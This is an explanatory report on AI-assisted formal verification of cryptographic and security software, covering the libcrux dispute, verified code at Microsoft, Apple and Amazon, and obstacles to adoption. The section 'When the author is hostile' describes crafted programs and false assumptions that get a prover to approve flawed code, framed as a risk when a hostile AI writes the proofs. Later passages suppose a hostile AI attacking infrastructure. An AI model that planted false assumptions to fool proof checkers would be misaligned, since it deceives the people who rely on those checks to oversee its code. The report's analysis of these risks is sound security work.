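A failed proof attempt may reveal a bug in the code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an AI agent trying to verify an implementation of SHA-3, a standard hash function, could not complete one case of the proof. The code delivers its output in blocks of eight bytes. If one request stopped partway through a block, the next request wrote the rest of that block and then overwrote it with the following blocks. Programs that request all their output at once never trigger the bug, but two new encryption and signature standards use repeated requests. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

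An attacker who ran the same agent on the same code could have learned the same thing. A prover therefore gives both sides another way to find flaws in unverified code. Defenders gain the advantage once they have a valid proof, because the attacker's prover cannot find a violation that doesn't exist. Defenders can also run the prover on new code before they release it, but attackers can check old code that anyone can download just as early as defenders can.

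An attacker can also do more with one discovery than a defender can. *Chai* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for programs that misuse cryptographic libraries. Some login tokens, for instance, contain the key for checking their own signature. A library may correctly report that the signature matches the key, and an application may then assume that somebody trustworthy signed the token. An attacker can exploit this by signing a token with their own key and putting that key inside it. A proof that the library checks signatures correctly would not help, since the mistake is in the application.

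When Chai finds an ambiguity like this in one library, it checks every application that depends on that library. Attackers could do the same. Defenders would have to warn the maintainers of every affected application, while an attacker could choose the most valuable one.

### What went wrong in libcrux

Cryspen's libcrux, the cryptographic library that Signal uses in its newest protocol, is the best-documented recent case of flaws in software sold as verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in dispute with Cryspen, but one flaw in the unverified code caused decryption failures for Signal users.

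Kobeissi sorts the flaws into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes. The table matches these types with flaws from *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* and *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, two 2026 posts by his firm, Symbolic Software, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs".

| Type of failure | Example | What could have prevented it |
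|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a particular processor don't behave as the proof assumes | The same input gave different keys and signatures on some ARM machines | Testing on those machines, or a proof about the substitute code |
| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs accepted an all-zero shared secret, which an attacker could force | Extending the proof to the calling code |
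| The specification leaves out a rule that users need | Anybody could turn a valid signature into a second valid one | Somebody who knew about the rule |
| Code that joins verified parts has a simple mistake | Key generation altered the random seed before hashing it, losing 5 bits of randomness | Extending the proof to the joining code |
| The specification or proof is wrong | A lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Running the checker, and comparing specifications with the published standard |

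Another flaw, in hpke-rs, shows how ordinary these errors can be. The library gave each message a number that must never repeat under the same key, but kept count in 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages, or 50 days at 1,000 messages a second, the count would return to zero, and an attacker could then read or forge messages. The code did check for overflow, but until a one-line fix it compared the count with a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach.

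In the two cases from ML-KEM, the encryption standard that Signal uses, the specification was wrong but the shipped code was right, so no user was harmed. One specification left out a mathematical step that the code performed and a plain-English comment described correctly. A finished proof would still have checked the code against the wrong specification, and code with the same mistake could have passed.

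In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief scientist, Bhargavan (2026), gives better evidence that proofs work for the code they cover. Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, an older verified library. It has 135,000 lines generated from verified sources and 1,800 unverified lines, just over 1% of the total, that connect them to each machine. Bhargavan says that in nine years its developers found errors in the specifications twice, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified lines. He has an interest in the result, but Kobeissi also counted most of the flaws outside the proofs. Bhargavan wrote on 12 February that nobody had found a bug in verified code. Symbolic Software replied by pointing to the false lemma and the wrong specifications, all of which had gone unnoticed because Cryspen's build skipped the proofs.

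Bhargavan says Cryspen never claimed to have verified all of libcrux, and the library is still in pre-release. Kobeissi objects that Cryspen's marketing suggested it had. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon says it has verified only portions of its libraries and checks the proofs after every change. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* lists the limits of the theorem for another project, Jolt, including that the theorem doesn't show which version of the code a program will select. Publishing limits like these helps testers decide where to look, though it doesn't remove any flaws.

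### When the author is hostile

The libcrux errors were accidental, but Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examined what someone could do on purpose. Cryspen's tool translates Rust code into a form that a prover can check, and Symbolic Software wrote five small programs to exploit gaps between the code and its translation. One sets a bit in a secret key that the standard says it must clear, then tells the prover to assume that the bit is clear. Given this contradiction, the prover approves every later claim about the function. The program still makes valid signatures, so ordinary tests don't expose the flaw.

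Another program implements a cipher that rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The prover's rules specify only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, so it would accept a much weaker cipher with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6. Three of the five programs passed full verification.

These are a critic's demonstrations, not flaws found in a shipped library, and a reviewer who listed every assumption would notice the false one. They matter more if the proof's author is a hostile AI. The argument for trusting a proof from an untrusted author covers only the theorem that the checker sees. If the author also writes the annotations, or can choose code that the translator handles badly, the recipient has to inspect the annotations and the translation too.

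### Attacks outside the model

Buterin gives examples of insecure systems whose proofs were correct. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method that is provably as hard to break as factoring a large number n, the product of two secret primes. It encrypts a message m as m² mod n, and only someone who knows the primes can find the square root. Ronald Rivest soon noticed that the proof also shows how to attack the system. Most squares have four square roots mod n, and anyone who knows two that are not negatives of each other can work out the primes.

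If n = 77, which is 7 × 11, an attacker can pick 10, compute 10² mod 77 = 23, and trick the owner into decrypting 23. The owner may return 45, which is also a square root of 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now has the secret. The proof covered attackers who only see encrypted messages, not those who can get messages of their choice decrypted.

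Hardware also leaks information through its power use, so someone who measures a chip during many encryptions may be able to work out the key, even if the software is perfect. Researchers have proved that some designs resist attackers who can observe a limited number of points in a circuit. But real signals can also reveal how a value has changed, and some of these proofs don't account for that.

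Buterin's remedy is to describe a program's intended behaviour in many different ways and prove that the descriptions agree. A programmer might write a fast version and a slow, readable one, and ask ten friends to list properties the program should have. Any disagreement reveals an error in the program or in a description. This is a good way to catch slips such as the wrong constant in the libcrux specification, but it would have helped Rabin only if one of the friends had thought of Rivest's attack.

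### Old code during the transition

Like a patch, a verified program protects people only once they install it. After that, they no longer need patches for the flaws the proof rules out. But existing software stays exposed until somebody verifies it, replaces it or puts protection in front of it, as ARIA proposed to do with its firewall.

The fastest code is often the last to be verified. The $467 verification covered the library's portable code but not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed. In libcrux, code of this kind produced different keys on different machines. Companies that handle a lot of encrypted traffic have good reason to run the fast versions, so they get little benefit from the proof unless someone verifies those versions too.

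Ethereum's developers have more to lose than most, but they are still far from verifying the whole system. In October 2026 they were publishing proofs on the forum ethresear.ch about single parts of it, such as one built-in contract. Meanwhile, AI is adding new code everywhere, and Buterin expects the number of bugs to rise by default. Whatever happens with proofs, most systems will have to rely on patching for years, so the low patching figures from Project Glasswing are more worrying than anything in the libcrux dispute.

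### How intruders got in

Proofs about code help against attackers who get in through faulty code. In April 2026 hackers linked to North Korea took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project Kelp DAO after compromising internal systems used by another company, LayerZero Labs, according to *Vitalik Says AI Formal Verification Can Harden Crypto*. Runtime Verification, a firm that audits such projects, titled its post on the case "KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway." A proof about Kelp's contracts would probably have made no difference, though one about the internal systems might have helped, depending on how the hackers got in.

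Mythos helped one of Anthropic's partner banks stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which somebody had attempted by taking over a customer's email account and making fake phone calls. The fraud relied on deceiving people, so proving the bank's code correct would not have prevented it. Galois mentions an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attackers used Claude and GPT models, but does not say how they tried to get in.

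Breunig mentions scares over LiteLLM and Axios, two packages that many programs include. In such supply-chain attacks, an attacker slips harmful code into a package that others install automatically. Proof-carrying code could help, but the specification would have to include a useful property of the package, such as never sending files over the internet. Such a property is hard to specify for a package like Axios, whose purpose is to send data.

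A proof about the victim's own code would not clearly have prevented any of these cases. But they were not chosen to be representative, and attackers' methods will change. Models like Mythos make unknown flaws much easier to exploit, so more intruders may rely on them. If verification then blocks that route, attackers will turn to stolen passwords and to persuading people. A secure core could still limit the damage, for example by refusing any large transfer until the owner confirms it on a separate device. This would stop a thief who has only the owner's password, but not one who has talked the owner into confirming.

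## Who uses verified software, and what slows adoption

By October 2026, verified code was running in phones, browsers, cloud servers and blockchains. Usually a technology company had verified one small security component and left the rest of its product unchanged.

### Replacing one part at a time

Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016 and ran it with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The team wanted to build verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, which protects web traffic. In *Project Everest*, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues explain that they chose parts companies could install one at a time, because a verified operating system would have forced users to replace everything at once.

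Everest's cryptographic code now runs in Firefox, Linux, Python and the WireGuard VPN. The project also produced EverParse, a tool that generates verified parsers, which split incoming messages into their fields. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used EverParse to check the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves its virtual networks. Attackers can write such messages, and a mistake in parsing one could give them control of the host machine.

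Even so, the team never attempted HTTPS itself and did not finish verifying the step in which two computers agree on their encryption keys.

Several companies have since verified code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Microsoft's engineers write ordinary Rust code for its SymCrypt library, which Windows and Azure use. The Aeneas tool translates the code into Lean, turning a function that changes a list in place into one that returns a new list. The team then proves that, for every valid input, the translated code gives the same result as a Lean version of the published standard. In July 2026, Microsoft announced complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

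In May 2026, Apple published its own proofs for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA (a signature standard) code in corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple proved that its C code matches the standards, then that each hand-tuned assembly routine matches the C routine it replaces. The work took more than 50,000 proof steps and exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong results in rare cases. Apple says ordinary tests would not have caught it.

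Amazon's hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server, has a separate component for keeping those customers apart, called the Nitro Isolation Engine. In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was running on all servers with Amazon's new Graviton5 chip. Its Isabelle models and proofs come to 330,000 lines, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

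To prove confidentiality, Amazon showed that if two states of the system look the same to an observer before an operation, they still look the same afterwards. If a program could write 1 to a public register whenever a private register held 1, two machines that differed only in their private registers could end up with different public registers, and an observer could work out the secret. The proof rules this out for every operation it covers, apart from disclosures that the specification permits.

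Amazon also uses verified code to protect privacy in statistics. Its Clean Rooms service lets companies analyse pooled data without showing each other the records, and can add random noise to the results. Suppose a query counts the people with some disease, and one person's record raises the true count from n to n + 1. If the service adds a whole number z with probability proportional to e^(−|z|/t), any published count is at most e^(1/t) times as likely in one case as in the other. With t = 10 that factor is about 1.105, so the published count reveals very little about any one person.

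Differential privacy's guarantee depends on the added noise having exactly the right distribution, and researchers have broken it in other systems by exploiting rounding errors. Amazon therefore uses samplers proved correct in Lean, as *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes.

The blockchain company StarkWare (2026) has used Lean to check the software that produces STARKs, its cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The software turns a program's run into polynomial equations, and a missing equation could let somebody "prove" a run that never happened. StarkWare proved that any solution to the equations of its first system corresponds to a correct run, and found no errors. Later work on its programming languages found small bugs, which the company fixed.

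These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, which also describe what their proofs leave out.

| Verified code | What lies outside the proof |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's ML-KEM and SHA-3 | the accuracy of its models of some processor instructions and low-level memory code |
| Apple's ML-KEM and ML-DSA | the C compiler, some message lengths in ML-DSA, and leaks of secrets through timing |
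| Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | management of attached devices and of interrupts, the Rust compiler, and the hardware |
| Amazon's noise samplers | the tool that turns the Lean code into the deployed program |
| StarkWare's systems | some of the building blocks of its Cairo language, and parts of its newest system |

### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering (*Prediction*, 2025). He argued that AI will make proofs much cheaper, that people will need proofs because they cannot review all the code AI writes, and that a strict proof checker suits language models because it rejects their mistakes.

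He argues that, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line program would take 5,000 person-days, or roughly $4.5 million if a specialist costs $200,000 for 220 days' work. If AI cut the cost a hundredfold, to $45,000, many more programs would be worth verifying.

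Kleppmann also notes that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Suppose bugs will cost a program's users $1 million and its developer $20,000. Even the $45,000 proof is then a bad investment for the developer, but an excellent one for the developer and users combined. Cheaper proofs narrow this gap but do not close it, so Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment is also relevant here.

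The main objection to the prediction is that many organizations never decide precisely what their software should do. Companies that struggle to keep their tests up to date are unlikely to write formal specifications and hold up a release until a proof passes. On this view, lighter methods, such as automated tests of general properties, will spread first. By June 2026 Lean's editor extension had about 250,000 installations, compared with a million users for Hatfield-Dodds's testing library. Lean became popular first among mathematicians.

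The 2026 releases from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft are weaker evidence for Kleppmann's argument than their timing suggests, because all three companies began the work before he wrote. The way people now work is better evidence. Microsoft's AI agents write and repair proofs, and Son Ho of the SymCrypt team said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process at the company Runtime Verification, which uses two commercial AI provers on cryptographic code already in production.

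So far the prediction is coming true for cryptography and a few other security components, but ordinary business software shows little sign of it. Kleppmann expected culture to become the limiting factor once the technology was ready, but several of the remaining obstacles are more concrete.

### Knowing what to prove

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* points out that nobody can verify a program without a specification to verify it against. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers this the main bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. For example, someone who asks an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could want 1, 2, 3, 4, or could want 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number dropped entirely. An AI could prove a program correct for either reading, but only the person who asked knows which one is right.

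Lahiri wants AI to turn such requests into formal statements that people can check, a task he calls intent formalization. Checking them is hard even for experts. In one case, reviewers rated a specification as "strong" even though it allowed wrong answers. It was for finding the items that two lists share, and it required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the right answer, 2, 3, but also 2 alone or an empty list. The fix is to require an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

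An automated check found this error by testing the specification on deliberately wrong answers, as Xie and colleagues did with theirs. Someone has to supply correct answers and choose realistic mistakes, so the method can reveal weaknesses in a specification but can't certify that it is good.

Asking people about examples can also help. TiCoder has an AI write several versions of a program, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks were small, and Lahiri lists software that has side effects or does many things at once as an open problem.

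This helps to explain why cryptography is so far ahead. The US standards agency NIST had already published ML-KEM in mathematical detail. Microsoft's Lean version follows the standard loop by loop, so reviewers can compare the two. The team also runs it on official test data. Network formats have published standards too, and an AI system that Lahiri describes used them to produce verified parsers for 20 formats.

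Most software has no clear specification. De Moura told The Peterman Post that even Lean's simplifier, which rewrites formulas into simpler ones, lacks one because users keep asking for different behaviour.

### Experts and upkeep

Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. The companies that have shipped verified code mostly have such people on staff or hire them from outside. StarkWare's advisers include Jeremy Avigad, who directs a centre for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon. Apple describes a "tremendous investment of time and deep expertise" and had Galois build one of its tools.

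With AI, these specialists at Microsoft increasingly design specifications, review theorem statements and direct agents, so each can cover more code. But a company still needs somebody who can tell whether a theorem states the intended property, and a small maker of industrial equipment may not have anyone who can.

Maintaining proofs used to deter companies even after they had paid for them. De Moura says verifying a program normally took ten times as long as writing it, and every later change to the code could break proofs whose purpose nobody remembered. He says Amazon has used formal verification for decades, but only on its most critical components because of the cost.

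Microsoft keeps its proofs separate from the Rust code. When an engineer changes the code, the tools can translate it again and rerun the proofs. If one fails, either the proof needs updating or the change has introduced a bug. Agents do much of the repair, but the result must pass Lean's checks, and the final theorem must still state the intended guarantee without new, unreviewed assumptions.

Lahiri points out that most software work modifies existing programs. When a program changes, its specification may have to change as well. If a developer asks for a cache that stores recent answers, someone has to decide whether users may now see slightly outdated data. Only then can an AI keep the old proof working or write a new one.

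### Speed and old code

Verified code can be fast. Everest's versions of two widely used cryptographic algorithms were the fastest available when the team released them. In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Kostic, Becker and colleagues report performance gains of 2.08 to 2.78 times for Amazon's verified ML-KEM code on the company's Graviton chips. Amazon's noise samplers for one common distribution run more than twice as fast as a standard library's.

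In these projects the researchers designed the code for speed and fitted the proofs to it. When programmers instead reshape a program to make it easy to prove, it can become much slower, as with the Zstandard decompressor that ran ten times slower than the standard one. Performance is therefore less a permanent limit on verification than another reason why it takes skill.

Existing code is a harder obstacle. Amazon had not designed its original hypervisor for verification, so its engineers wrote the isolation component from scratch, in a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, which was still mostly C when the company announced the project. Apple verified existing C code, but its engineers first had to translate it by hand into a modelling language.

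All three companies concentrated on code that they own and that many products share. Few others would pay to rewrite a hospital's billing system or a factory's control software, whose original programmers may have left long ago. Even Rust code needs checking, because programmers can mark passages as "unsafe" to switch off some of the language's protections. According to Lean's June slides, about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem come from such passages. A Google team is building a tool, Anneal, that lets programmers write Lean specifications beside this code.

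### What buyers can tell

A buyer usually cannot judge what "formally verified" covers. Symbolic Software points out that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified with "the highest level of assurance". According to flyingpenguin's commentary on the dispute, *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Cryspen's proof tools checked only 58.4% of the ML-KEM code that users deploy. The post also quotes Bhargavan's admission that the company "did not do great" with its security advisories, which warn users about flaws.

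Careful vendors can overstate their results too. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but Amazon verified only its isolation component. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proofs for that component cover the core operations for running virtual machines and only some of the handling of memory faults. Unlike the rest of the hypervisor, the component can access customers' data directly, so a mistake in its unverified code could expose that data. A buyer would have to read the technical papers to learn what the proofs leave out.

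If buyers cannot tell a thorough proof from a narrow one, they will not pay more for the thorough one, and vendors have less reason to produce it. Microsoft has partly solved this for its own engineers with automatically generated web pages that list what the team proved about each function and under which assumptions. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect its source code and proofs. Buyers would benefit from a common format for this information that also states whether the vendor rechecks the proofs before every release.

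Companies can also spread verified code without persuading customers of its value. Amazon's isolation engine is always on for customers who rent Graviton5 servers, so they get the proof's protection even if they have never heard of it. Many of them can also gain performance by switching. InfoQ (2026) reports that the database company ClickHouse gained 36% in performance over the previous generation without changing its code.

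### What governments can do

Public money paid for much of the early work, including HACMS in the United States and INRIA's share of Everest. Two later DARPA programmes address obstacles to adoption. PROVERS aims to let engineers without formal training use proof tools and keep proofs up to date. TRACTOR aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically. The main British counterpart is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which now focuses on cybersecurity.

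Policy on memory safety sets vendors an easier goal than full verification. In *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director urged software makers to adopt languages that prevent memory errors, and also recommended formal methods. In voluntary guidance later that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI asked suppliers of critical infrastructure to publish a plan for dealing with memory errors by the start of 2026. Memory safety makes a good first rule because it means much the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each product.

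US federal agencies may only buy cryptographic products that accredited laboratories have tested against FIPS 140, a government standard. The government could also require a proof for algorithms such as ML-KEM, now that several companies have shown this is feasible. A similar rule for hospital record systems would achieve little, because they have no agreed specification, so vendors could comply by proving something trivial.

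Governments could help most by supplying specifications. Apple and Microsoft each translated NIST's ML-KEM standard into a formal language, and Cryspen's translation contained mistakes. If NIST published an official machine-readable version with each standard, many companies could prove their code against it, and reviewers would have one text to check. A mistake in that text would affect everyone who relied on it, so it would need unusually careful review.

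### Power, water and hospitals

A hostile AI that wanted to do physical harm would probably rather attack power grids, water systems or hospitals than a privacy service. Engineers who build equipment for such infrastructure seldom use formal methods. Kleppmann wrote in 2025 that these methods were uncommon even among people who work on medical devices and aircraft. Railways are a partial exception, since the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro have relied on formally developed safety software since 1998. But that software guards against accidents, which are easier to anticipate than attacks.

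These operators do benefit from verified components inside general products. A hospital that sends data through Azure already relies on EverParse, and its Windows computers will get Microsoft's verified encryption when it reaches the standard release. But specialized equipment such as a pump controller may stay in service for decades, and its manufacturer may have neither a specification for it nor anyone who could write one.

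Past attacks suggest that verified software would have helped only sometimes. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, exploited a memory error in Windows. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out that error, but Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack and many hospital computers did not have it. Hospitals would probably have been just as slow to install a verified replacement.

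The attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen passwords. In 2023 hackers took over an internet-connected controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that apparently still had its factory password. A firewall like the one ARIA considered could have blocked strangers from reaching that controller, if the authority had installed it and changed the firewall's default password.
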